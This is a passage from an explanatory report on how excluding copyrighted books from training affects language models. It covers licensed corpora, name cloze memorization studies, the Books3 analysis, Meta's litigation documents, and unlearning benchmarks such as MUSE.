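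Kandpal and colleagues excluded text written by language models, because it is unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed works. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) is more permissive, combining open text and government documents with a large amount of synthetic text, taken only from permissively licensed models. But a model with permissively licensed weights may have been trained on text that was not openly licensed.

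Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 300 billion tokens from this and other collections. Their model answered 53% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark correctly, compared with 6% for a model trained on the Common Pile mixture. On the MBPP programming test, the scores were 38% and 22%. But on HellaSwag, PIQA, OpenBookQA and Winogrande, their model did about as well as the Common Pile model and worse than models trained on unlicensed text. It did worse than the Common Pile model on Lambada, which uses passages from novels.

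The model improved on the kinds of tasks that the added material covered. In shorter training runs, removing the instruction, reasoning and mathematics data, much of it synthetic, cut the GSM8K score from 47% to 3%, while removing the web pages cut it only to 41%. The synthetic text contained many mathematics problems, which taught the model to solve them, but it helped little with everyday activities.

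Nguyen and colleagues also removed Wikipedia articles about films, sporting events and living people, to reduce the risk of the model giving false information about real people. A model trained on their collection may therefore know less about popular culture for reasons unrelated to copyright.

A small model trained on a different mixture can do very well on HellaSwag. In *Mimir* (unrelated to the Norwegian Mímir project), Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) trained a Danish model with 1.78 billion weights on what they call "permissible" data. Its latest version scored 83.9 on HellaSwag, compared with 88.6 for Alibaba's much larger Qwen 3.5 9B, and its average on seven English tests was slightly higher than Qwen's.

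The model's high score does not show that openly licensed text is enough. "Permissible" data also includes text that owners supplied by agreement and text that research institutions may use under a European copyright exception. Google's Gemma 4 31B generated or checked much of the training material, and Google presumably trained Gemma on unlicensed text. The score may also be due partly to training on similar tasks, since 17% of the original training data came from an earlier collection made up largely of multiple-choice tasks. The model's unusual architecture may also have helped.

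Gemma probably passed on more knowledge in some tasks than in others. Some exercises added little of Gemma's own knowledge, because the model had to restore missing or scrambled parts of an openly licensed document and the correct answer had to appear word for word in that document. In others, Gemma corrected flawed answers in a set of about a million English conversations, and the researchers accepted 457,400 of its replacements. Those replacements could contain information that Gemma had learned from copyrighted books or from web pages about them.

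Developers of historical models have seen modern material return this way. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI transcription tools sometimes inserted modern facts into old texts. They also used Claude to judge talkie's answers during fine-tuning, and after this stage an earlier version of the model wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a source passage published before 1913 and a short list of common function words.

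Whether synthetic text restores a model's knowledge of particular novels probably depends on what kind of text the developer requests. A million mathematics problems are unlikely to include the ending of a crime novel, but the same number of questions about popular books might. A developer could test this by training two models on the Common Pile, adding synthetic text for only one, and asking both about recent novels that have no Wikipedia article.

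Schneider-Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their model's factual knowledge is limited, which they attribute partly to its small size. Under agreements with two Danish providers, they also obtained book descriptions, reviews and encyclopedia articles, and used Gemma to turn these into exercises in summarizing, describing and answering questions. The model could therefore learn about a novel from licensed text without training on the novel itself.

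## What deployed models know about books in pirated collections

In the experiments so far, researchers trained their own models, most of them small. Only OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o without novels, but outsiders can compare its answers about books it probably trained on with its answers about other books.

### The name cloze test

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) used a test called name cloze to find out which novels a model has memorized. They hid a character's name in a passage of 40 to 60 tokens that contained no other names, and the model had to fill it in. In a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, for example, the narrator is about to interview a man she knows nothing about, and silently curses someone for not giving her a short biography of him. The model has to identify that person as Kate.

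Nothing in the passage points to Kate rather than Emma or Sophie, so a model that often gets such questions right has probably trained on the book or on quotations from it. One of the researchers took the test without looking anything up and got every answer wrong. Always guessing "Mary", the most common name, would score 0.6%.

Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the original ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction in English.

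| Works | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy novels | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Novels from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

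GPT-4 supplied 98% of the missing names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first *Harry Potter* novel and 57% in *1984*. BERT, an older model that Google trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus, scored close to zero on almost every book, but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The researchers found that novel in BookCorpus, which suggests that the test does detect training data.

GPT-4's scores were also higher for books quoted more often on the web. The researchers searched Google for ten-word strings from random passages of each book. The rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Strings from the first *Harry Potter* novel averaged about 3,000 results each, compared with 41 for *A Game of Thrones*. Many matches for copyrighted books were on sites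 such as Goodreads, where readers post reviews and quotations, and LitCharts, which publishes study guides. A developer that deleted its ebook of *Harry Potter* would therefore still have much of the novel's exact wording in its web data.

### Dating a passage and following it

Chang and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 did better on other tasks when the book had a high name cloze score. They compared the highest-scoring tenth of the books with the lowest-scoring tenth.

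In one task, the model read a 250-word passage and guessed when the book was first published. GPT-4's guesses were off by an average of 0.6 years for the books it knew best and 14.5 years for those it knew least. It may have recognized a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, and recalled the date from an encyclopedia instead of working it out from the style.

The other task was to estimate how much time passes in the story during the passage, which requires following the events. The correlation between GPT-4's estimates and human ones was 0.50 for the best-known books and 0.27 for the least known, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers compared the top and bottom fifths of the books instead, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.46. Knowing a book clearly helped GPT-4 recall a fact about it, but there is little sign that it helped GPT-4 follow the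 events in a passage.

### The Books3 natural experiment

These comparisons can't show how much a pirated copy adds to what a model knows about a book, because the books GPT-4 knows best are also the ones people write about most. Jia and Nagaraj (*Cloze Encounters*, 2025) tried to separate the effect of the pirated copy from the effect of other writing about the book. They gave name cloze tests to six models on 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3 and 6,567 were not.

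Comparing books in Books3 with other books would be misleading, since people presumably upload the books that they and others want to read. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the test score only through whether a book is in Books3. Books3 covers some years much more heavily than others. Almost 14% of its books came out in 2013 or 2014, probably because the site they came from was more active then, and few came out after 2019. In the sample, a book from a year that supplied 7% of Books3 was about 54 percentage points more likely to be in the collection than a book from a year that supplied none.

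In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of Books3 = (difference in score between years) ÷ (difference in the share of books in Books3).

As an invented example, suppose 80% of the books from 2013 are in Books3 and a model names 13.7% of the missing words in books from that year. For 2022, the figures are 20% and 12.0%. The share of books in Books3 differs by 60 percentage points and the model's score by 1.7, so the estimated effect of being in Books3 is 1.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.8 points. The real calculation uses all the years at once.

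| Model | Average score | Effect of Books3, in points | Effect relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | +2.8 | +23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | +2.3 | +21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | +1.3 | +9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | +1.0 | +7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | +1.1 | +7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | +0.1 | None detected |

The percentages in the last column make the effect look larger than it is. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 23% gain means about three more correct names per hundred. These figures come from the February 2025 draft, and the May 2025 version gives the same ranges. All six models are now old, and the larger models of 2026 may have memorized more of each book.

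The scores probably reflect informed guessing as well as memorization. About 70% of the books with a recorded genre were nonfiction, and the missing name could be a person, place or organization. Someone who hasn't read a history of the Blitz might still guess "London". This may partly explain why these models, except the small Llama, averaged 11% to 16%, while GPT-4 had scored only about 3% on bestselling novels.

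### Does publication year affect the score in other ways?

The method works only if publication year affects a model's score solely through Books3, which is doubtful. A book from 2015 probably has more online reviews, previews and blog posts than one from 1985. A book from 2023 came out after GPT-3.5 Turbo's main training data ends, so that model could hardly have learned it from any source. Jia and Nagaraj adjusted for the number of reviews and ratings on Goodreads, and the results barely changed, but Goodreads is only one site.

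A simpler comparison by Jia and Nagaraj also gives some reason for doubt. It measures how much better each model did on books from 2011 to 2020 than on all other books. Not every book from that decade is in Books3, so if Books3 were the only cause, this difference should be smaller than the estimated effect of Books3. For Claude, Gemini and Llama 70B it was more than twice as large, at 2.7, 3.3 and 3.1 points. Even Llama 8B did 1.1 points better on books from that decade, although the main method found no effect for it. Something else about books from those years seems to have raised the scores. Jia and Nagaraj describe the two sets of results as consistent, but that is fair only for the GPT models.

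The margins of error may also be too narrow, because they are calculated as if the books were independent, but the instrument has only one value for each publication year. The estimates for Claude and Gemini are barely statistically significant even with these margins.

The effect could also look too small because Llama 70B had probably trained on pirated copies of many of the comparison books. Jia and Nagaraj needed the full text of every book to write the questions, and they took it from Library Genesis, the shadow library that Meta also used. If Llama 70B did train on those copies, the comparison was partly between books with two pirated copies in the training data and books with one.

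Jia and Nagaraj infer that companies besides Meta trained on Books3. The results fit that, but training on another pirated collection with a similar spread of publication years would produce the same pattern. Giving the test to a model known not to have trained on Books3, such as Comma, would help check this. If Comma also did better on books from 2013 than on those from 2022, publication year would matter for some other reason.

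### Popular and obscure books

Jia and Nagaraj also split the books into four groups by popularity on Goodreads. The effect of Books3 was larger for less popular books, and they attribute this to the smaller amount of substitute text about those books.

For the most popular group, the estimated effect was negative, as if including a book in Books3 made models worse at recalling it. Jia and Nagaraj call this puzzling and suggest that access to the full text might hurt recall. A likelier explanation is that publication year is a poor instrument for these books. Nineteenth-century books that still have thousands of readers are usually classics with many free copies online, and models recall them very well. But few of the books in Books3 were published then, so the method would attribute the high scores for *Alice* and *Dracula* to their absence from Books3.

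The same bias may be present in the other groups, so the true difference between popular and obscure books could be smaller than estimated. Still, the finding helps to settle which assumption is more realistic in the invented example of the famous and obscure novels. If models needed many mentions of a detail to learn it, a pirated copy of an obscure book would make little difference, but it appears to make some, at least for larger models. Removing obscure books would therefore cause a small but real loss of detail about them, while removing a famous book would take away little of the model's knowledge of it.

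Average name cloze scores hide very large differences between books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50 exactly. Most models had not memorized most of the books, even in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. *Memorization* (2025) also reports that popular books are easier to extract.

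### Recalling names and general ability

Jia and Nagaraj call their name cloze measure "LLM performance", and write that their results refute the claim that any single source has a negligible effect on it. Chang and colleagues designed name cloze to detect memorization, and the law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* (2025) that relabelling it doesn't make it a test of general ability. A model that can supply the name "Grover" in a children's fantasy novel isn't necessarily better at translating a letter or summarizing a report.

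Sag is right about this, and Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that the test is narrow. They tested each model only on the content of the books, so the study cannot show whether Books3 improved a model's reasoning, its writing or its knowledge of anything outside those books. It does provide evidence about one kind of collateral loss, the loss of detailed knowledge of less popular books.

### Meta's tests of book data

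The best evidence of how books affect a commercial model's general ability comes from Meta's internal documents, which lawyers for the authors suing Meta quoted at length in the *Kadrey* lawsuit. According to the ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta downloaded Library Genesis in October 2022 to see whether its books would be valuable as training data, and planned to license those books or similar ones if they were.

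*Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes a Meta document on the first results, from tests that December. The document concluded that "the upside from using these," meaning copyrighted works such as the fiction in Library Genesis, "is negligible" and that the legal limitations were significant. The plaintiffs' lawyers write that Meta never trained a Llama model on that first download.

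The quoted passage doesn't name the benchmarks or give any scores, so it's hard to know what "negligible" meant. The result may also be weak evidence about a model trained without any modern fiction. Meta included Books3 in the training data for Llama 1, which it released two months later. If the test models were also trained on Books3, they had already learned from tens of thousands of novels, and the experiment measured only the benefit of adding more. Employees also often said they wanted novels for "creativity", which multiple-choice benchmarks don't measure.

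Meta changed its mind within months, and in spring 2023 it decided to train on Library Genesis and downloaded it again. The lawyers argued that the pirated books made Llama only "marginally better" relative to some competitors. They had reason to play down the benefit because they wanted to show that piracy was unnecessary, but they also argued that Meta considered books highly valuable. A small benefit would explain both decisions, since it might not justify a large licence fee but could still make free books attractive.

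Meta's licensing plans fit this explanation. The company checked one publisher's catalogue against Library Genesis, found about 90% of the titles there, and dropped the deal. In June 2024, while planning Llama 4, staff estimated that Meta had collected only 5% of the world's book content. They proposed licensing 10–20% of the model's text and approaching only the publishers with the most material Meta lacked. The value of a publisher's books to Meta therefore depended on what Meta already had.

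### One book and a whole library

In an April 2025 blog post, Nick Vincent, who writes about the value of training data, argued that the Meta expert's figure of less than 0.06% for a single book matters only if every author negotiates alone. He also pointed out that such estimates depend on the model's size, the length of training and chance variation between training runs. He would prefer estimates for larger groups, such as all the books from one publisher or a whole industry.

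Suppose a library of 200,000 books raises a benchmark score by two points, and two identical training runs typically differ by half a point. Researchers would have to remove about 50,000 average books before the loss was as large as this chance variation.

A two-point gain could still be worth a lot of money. Meta forecast that generative AI would bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. The $100 million it considered spending on licences is about 0.02% of the lower figure, and would come to $500 a book for a library of about 200,000 books. Benchmarks such as MMLU could also understate the benefit, because Meta wanted books partly to help Llama handle long texts, and a typical MMLU question is only a few lines long.

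## Unlearning novels and news articles

Researchers have mainly used the *Harry Potter* novels and BBC news articles to study how unlearning copyrighted works affects the rest of a model.

### The "Who's Harry Potter" method

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) of Microsoft tried to remove the *Harry Potter* novels from the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B. As far as they knew, nobody had previously published an effective unlearning technique for generative language models. The unlearning took about one hour of processor time, compared with more than 184,000 hours to pretrain the model.

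They first considered reversing ordinary training, so that the model would become less likely to predict each word of the novels. But suppose Harry says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry". Punishing the model for predicting it would mostly teach the model to forget how people introduce themselves. In a sentence about Harry's two best friends, making "Ron" less likely would just leave "Hermione" as the most likely answer. Eldan and Russinovich therefore wanted to give the model a plausible alternative for each token, the one that a model that had never trained on the books might predict. They did this in four steps:

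1. They trained a copy of the model further on the novels. This "reinforced" copy tends to bring up Harry Potter even when a prompt barely hints at him, so the tokens it favours are probably specific to the books.
2. They had GPT-4 list distinctive terms from the novels with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The final list had about 1,500 terms.
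3. They ran the original model on the text with these terms replaced and recorded its score for every possible next token. They then lowered the score of any token that the reinforced copy favoured more.
4. They fine-tuned the original model on the real text of the books, with the highest-scoring generic tokens as the correct answers.

The calculation in the third step is

v_generic = v_renamed − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_renamed),

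where each v is a list of scores, one per token, and α was 5. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the original model gives "Ron" a score of 6 and "Sarah" a score of 5, while the reinforced copy gives them 12 and 4. The generic score for "Ron" is 6 − 5 × 6 = −24, and "Sarah" stays at 5. The model therefore learns to say that Harry's best friend is Sarah.

The method reduced the model's familiarity score from 0.290 to 0.007 on 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books. The model's scores on general benchmarks fell much less.

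| Benchmark | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy set | 74.4 | 72.4 |
| ARC, challenge set | 44.0 | 41.4 |
| BoolQ | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| HellaSwag | 57.7 | 55.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| PIQA | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| Winogrande | 66.3 | 65.7 |
| Average | 61.9 | 60.5 |

Eldan and Russinovich describe performance on these benchmarks as "almost unaffected". The losses are small, but all seven scores fell, by 1.4 points on average. There was no comparison model retrained without the novels, so we can't tell exactly how much of the loss came from the unlearning procedure and how much from removing the novels themselves. The procedure probably caused most of it, because seven novels are a tiny part of the 2 trillion tokens in Llama 2's training data.

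The benchmarks also did not detect a more obvious side effect. When asked who Harry Potter is, the unlearned model answered that he is a British actor, writer and director. Eldan and Russinovich's forget set combined 2.1 million tokens from the novels with about a million tokens of invented blog posts, discussions and wiki-style entries about the books. They were therefore removing knowledge that a model retrained without the novels would have kept. They acknowledge that the model may forget the Wikipedia article as an unwanted side effect, and assume that a little more training would restore it, but report no test of this.

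The model retained some knowledge, including the insult "Mudblood", and still listed Hogwarts among fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich released the model so that others could look for more surviving knowledge, and later auditors did. Eldan and Russinovich expected the method to work less well on nonfiction, which has fewer distinctive names and often contains ideas that a list of replacements can't cover.

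### Gradient ascent, preference optimization and task vectors

Other methods don't need a list of names, so a developer can apply them to any text. Gradient ascent is the reversed training that Eldan and Russinovich rejected. At each step it changes the weights θ to

θ + η g_f,

where g_f and η are, as before, the gradient of the loss on the forget set and the step size. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it can rise without limit as the probability approaches zero. As Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, gradient ascent therefore has no natural stopping point, and it can push the weights far from their original values.

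Negative preference optimization (NPO) begins in the same way but slows down as it succeeds. It compares the probability p_θ(x) that the changing model assigns to a text x with the probability p₀(x) from the original model, and minimizes the average over the forget set of

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p_θ(x) / p₀(x))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β is a constant, often 0.1. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step for each text multiplied by

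w = 2 / (1 + (p₀(x)/p_θ(x))^β).

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1 and the method is identical to gradient ascent. Suppose each token in a 100-token passage then becomes half as likely. The ratio p₀/p_θ is now 2¹⁰⁰. Raising it to the power 0.1 gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so w is about 0.002. The passage now has almost no effect on the model's updates, which limits the damage from further steps.

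Task vectors use ordinary training and then subtraction. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set until it knows the works even better, giving weights θ_ft, and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

θ_unlearned = θ − λ(θ_ft − θ).

The constant λ sets how far the weights move. This method is less likely to diverge than gradient ascent because fine-tuning on a text has a natural end point.

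### Protecting the retain set

Nothing in these formulas protects other knowledge, so developers usually add a second objective for the retain set. One option is to carry on with ordinary training on it, adding its average loss L_r to the forgetting objective and minimizing the sum. The other is to keep the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. For this, the developer adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over all positions in the retain set:

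KL = Σ p₀(v) · log(p₀(v) / p_θ(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they diverge.

Ordinary training can teach the model more about the retain set than it knew before, while the KL safeguard is meant only to preserve what the original model predicted. Those predictions aren't quite the right target either, because they may depend partly on the forget set, as Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*. A model might answer a question about the fan wiki correctly only because it has also trained on the novels, and a reference model retrained without the novels would then lack that answer too.

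### The MUSE benchmark

The most widely used test of these methods on copyrighted works is MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation). *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared eight methods on models with 7 billion weights. For the novels, the forget set was the *Harry Potter* books and the retain set was text from the *Harry Potter* fan wiki. This combination is demanding because the model has to lose the novels but keep the wiki's information about the same characters and spells.

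Lee and colleagues began with ICLM-7B, a model whose pretraining data did not include the novels. They fine-tuned one copy on the novels and the wiki to make the original model, and another on the wiki alone to make the retrained reference model. They then measured three things:

- copying, by giving the model the start of a passage and comparing its continuation with the real one
- knowledge of the novels, with questions such as what Aunt Petunia tells her son (that there is more in the frying pan)
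- knowledge of the fan wiki, with similar questions about the retain set

All three scores use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of two texts matches in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table's last column is the reference model's fan wiki score, 74.5, minus each method's fan wiki score.

| Model or method | Copying | Knowledge of the novels | Knowledge of the fan wiki | Damage from the procedure |
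|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | |
| Retrained reference model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 63.8 |
| Gradient ascent, KL safeguard | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 | 37.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 | 51.7 |
| NPO, KL safeguard | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 | 29.9 |
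| Task vectors | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 | 9.8 |
| "Who's Harry Potter" | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 10.9 |

Without a safeguard, gradient ascent and NPO left the model unable to answer any of the questions. NPO with the KL safeguard did best among the methods that brought both copying and knowledge of the novels near the reference model's level, but it still lowered the model's fan wiki score by a third. Task vectors preserved the model's knowledge of the wiki because they removed almost nothing.

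On MUSE, the "Who's Harry Potter" method greatly reduced copying but hardly affected the model's answers about the novels. However, Lee and colleagues tested a simplified version, which has no list of replacement names and no final fine-tuning. It only uses the reinforced copy to adjust the model's predictions as it generates text. Eldan and Russinovich had found that the reinforced copy was not enough by itself, and that without the replacement names the model still gave the real answers to basic prompts, such as one about Harry Potter's best friends. The MUSE result is consistent with their finding, but it is weak evidence about the full method.

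### Missing data and procedural damage in MUSE

Because MUSE includes a retrained reference model, the loss can be divided into its two parts. For NPO with the KL safeguard, the fan wiki score fell by 22.3 points:

66.9 − 44.6 = (66.9 − 74.5) + (74.5 − 44.6)

22.3 = −7.6 + 29.9

The loss from missing data is negative, so the model performed better on the fan wiki when it had not trained on the novels. The unlearning procedure therefore caused the whole loss and also cancelled out this gain. The gain may have occurred because the reference model was fine-tuned only on the wiki, while the original model was also fine-tuned on the novels, which contain about twice as much text.

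The size of the gain is uncertain. On the same benchmark in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the original model scored 69.1 on the fan wiki and the reference model scored 68.7, so missing data lowered the score by 0.4 points. The official test on the novels has only 100 questions, according to *DUET* (2026). If the fan wiki test is about as small, a different set of questions could easily move a score by four or five points. The safest reading is that missing data lowered scores on this test by little or nothing, and that NPO lowered them by roughly 22 to 30 points.

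The rule for when to stop training may have affected how much damage the methods did. Lee and colleagues checked the model after each pass through the data and stopped once it scored below the reference model on the retain set, or after ten passes. On the novels, the original model already scored below the reference, so most runs probably ended after one pass. If so, gradient ascent reduced the fan wiki score to zero in that single pass. A developer who checked more often could have stopped earlier, with less damage but also less forgetting.

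The models also learned both the novels and the wiki through fine-tuning, whereas a commercial model would have learned them during pretraining, among trillions of other tokens. This could bias the result either way. Knowledge from a brief fine-tuning run may be easier to destroy, which would exaggerate the damage to the fan wiki score. But a commercial model has also learned about Harry Potter from substitute text, so removing that knowledge may require a more aggressive procedure.

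The fan wiki is about as close to the forget set as a retain set can be, so a loss of 22.3 points there is compatible with the average loss of 1.4 points that Eldan and Russinovich found on general benchmarks. Similarly, when Wybitul and colleagues removed biology articles, they found more damage to medicine and chemistry than to unrelated subjects.

### News articles

For the news test, Lee and colleagues used BBC articles published after August 2023 and the base version of Llama 2 7B, which Meta had released before then. They divided the articles at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million tokens, and a third set that no model trained on.

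| Model or method | Copying | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent, KL safeguard | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO, KL safeguard | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| "Who's Harry Potter" | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 |

NPO with the KL safeguard lost 9.8 points. Only 0.2 of those came from the missing data, which is unsurprising because one BBC article rarely answers a question about another. The other 9.6 came from the unlearning procedure, even though it removed only about half of the knowledge it should have.

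The simplified "Who's Harry Potter" method lost 26.9 points on the news articles, compared with 3.3 on the novels, probably because the news forget and retain sets are the same kind of text. A copy of the model trained further on some BBC articles probably becomes better at predicting BBC articles in general, so lowering the scores of the tokens the copy favours hurts the model's answers about all of the articles. The fan wiki differs more from the novels in style, which may have protected it. This result supports Eldan and Russinovich's warning about nonfiction, although again only for part of their method.

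### Larger and repeated removals

A real developer would have to remove many works, often at different times. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of scale by collecting more news articles and enlarging the forget set in stages from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. With gradient ascent and NPO, knowledge of the retain set fell as the forget set grew. They also split the 3.3 million tokens into four equal parts and removed them one after another, and performance tended to fall sharply with each removal.

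Even the largest of these forget sets, at 3.3 million tokens, would be small in a copyright case. It equals roughly 24 novels of about 135,000 tokens each, while Books3 has about 196,000 books. If the damage kept growing with the size of the forget set, removing Books3 with these methods would make the model unusable. No one has tested a removal that large, and retraining would probably make more sense at that scale.

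Wuerkaixi and colleagues removed three *Harry Potter* novels from Llama 2 7B, one after another. They measured the model's knowledge of related material in the retain set and how well it completed sentences on a wide range of subjects. Language models generated those sentences to approximate what the models had learned in pretraining. The scores below are ROUGE scores from 0 to 1.

| Method | Overlap with the novels | Related material | General sentences |
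|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| NPO, KL safeguard | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| WAGLE | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| ALKN (Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method) | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

After three novels had been unlearned with NPO, even with a safeguard, the model could complete none of the general sentences by this measure, down from 76%. The best method, ALKN, kept 73% of the score on general sentences and 66% of the score on related material. Wuerkaixi and colleagues write in their introduction that ALKN retains over 95% of a model's utility after sufficient unlearning, but their results for *Harry Potter* don't support that. The experiment had no reference model, but the absence of three novels can hardly explain NPO's drop to zero, so nearly all of that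 loss must be damage from the procedure.

One proposed reason that repeated removal is so harmful is that the damage from each removal adds to the last. The other is that removing the first novel also weakens the model's memory of the second, which has the same characters and style, so removing the second at full strength goes too far. In an experiment on invented author biographies, removing groups of authors one after another from the same model did more damage than removing each group from a fresh copy, with a similar amount of forgetting.

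ALKN is a form of task vector designed to avoid both problems. It sets easier training targets for text the model has partly forgotten, changes different weights for each novel where possible, and makes smaller changes to weights that earlier removals have altered. A developer could also collect requests and process them together, though the law may not always allow the delay.

### Smaller losses from later methods

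Researchers have reported much smaller losses on MUSE since 2024. One reason to expect improvement is that a method can avoid some harmful changes. The earlier formula for damage to other text, ΔL_r ≈ η (g_r · g_f), is positive when the gradients for the two texts point in similar directions. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, remove the shared part and follow

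q = g_f − [(g_f · g_r) / (g_r · g_r)] g_r

instead. Since q · g_r = 0, a small step along q raises the loss on the forget set without changing the loss on the retain set, at least to a first approximation. The price is slower forgetting. If the two gradients are 30 degrees apart, a step of the same length achieves only half as much. Cai and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, invented authors and hazardous knowledge rather than novels.

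Zare Zade and colleagues report some of the best results on the novels. Their method changes attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model predicts the next one. They make a copy of the model and divide its attention scores by a number greater than 1, which spreads the weight more evenly. On a set of invented author biographies, this made the copy much worse at predicting facts but only slightly worse at predicting words such as "is" and "the". They then train the original model to imitate the copy on the forget set, with a safeguard on the retain set.

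| Model or method | Copying | Knowledge of the novels | Knowledge of the fan wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Retrained reference model | 14.4 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| NPO, KL safeguard | 54.4 | 36.7 | 61.4 |
| SimNPO, KL safeguard | 13.1 | 46.9 | 68.1 |
| Attention smoothing, KL safeguard | 5.3 | 28.6 | 62.5 |

Attention smoothing reduced knowledge of the novels to about the level of the reference model and lowered the fan wiki score by 6.6 points. Missing data accounted for 0.4 points of that drop and the unlearning procedure for the other 6.2. In the original MUSE results, the procedure accounted for a drop of 29.9 points with NPO. This is good evidence that most of the damage in 2024 was avoidable.

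SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original and adjusts for the length of each text. It reduced copying to the reference model's level while lowering the fan wiki score by only one point. Knowledge of the novels did not change. This is a failure for an author who wants the model to know nothing about a book, but a developer that only needs to prevent word-for-word copying might consider it close to ideal. The result may not carry over to other works, since SimNPO with the same safeguard left copying of the BBC articles at 43.8, more than twice the reference model's 20.2.

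Attention smoothing also worked less well on news. The model lost only 3.3 points on the retain set, but its knowledge of the articles it was meant to forget fell from 64.4 to 46.8, still well above the reference model's 32.8.

The two sets of results for NPO show why it is hard to compare papers. With the KL safeguard, NPO lost 22.3 points on the fan wiki in Lee and colleagues' experiment but only 7.7 in Zare Zade and colleagues' experiment. It also forgot much less in the later experiment, where copying remained at 54.4, compared with 17.0 in the earlier one. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) argue in *Forget What Comes Next* that testing each method at a single stopping point makes rankings unreliable. They compare methods across a range of strengths to see how much other knowledge each one loses for a given amount of forgetting.

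In recent work, stronger forgetting still causes a large loss of other knowledge. *SAUL* (2026) reduced copying to zero and knowledge of the novels to 0.8, but the fan wiki score fell from 66.9 to 48.3. However, *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than strong earlier methods on harmless questions close to the removed material, both on MUSE and on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. *EvoMU* (2026) also reports keeping much more knowledge of the retain set than several older methods. For news, *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses small helper models and reports strong results even with large and repeated removals.

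SAUL's result also illustrates the harm in forgetting too much. The reference model, which was not trained on the novels, still scored 28.9 on questions about them, partly because the fan wiki answers some of the same questions. Reducing that score to nearly zero removes knowledge that the model should have kept. Cong and colleagues prove a lower limit on this error. If a reference model would give a certain group of answers with probability ρ, and a developer reduces that probability to α or less, the unlearned model's predictions must differ from the reference model's by at least ρ − α. For example, if the wiki alone would lead a model to name Ron and Hermione as Harry's best friends 80% of the time, and the developer allows that answer only 5% of the time, the error is at least 75 percentage points.

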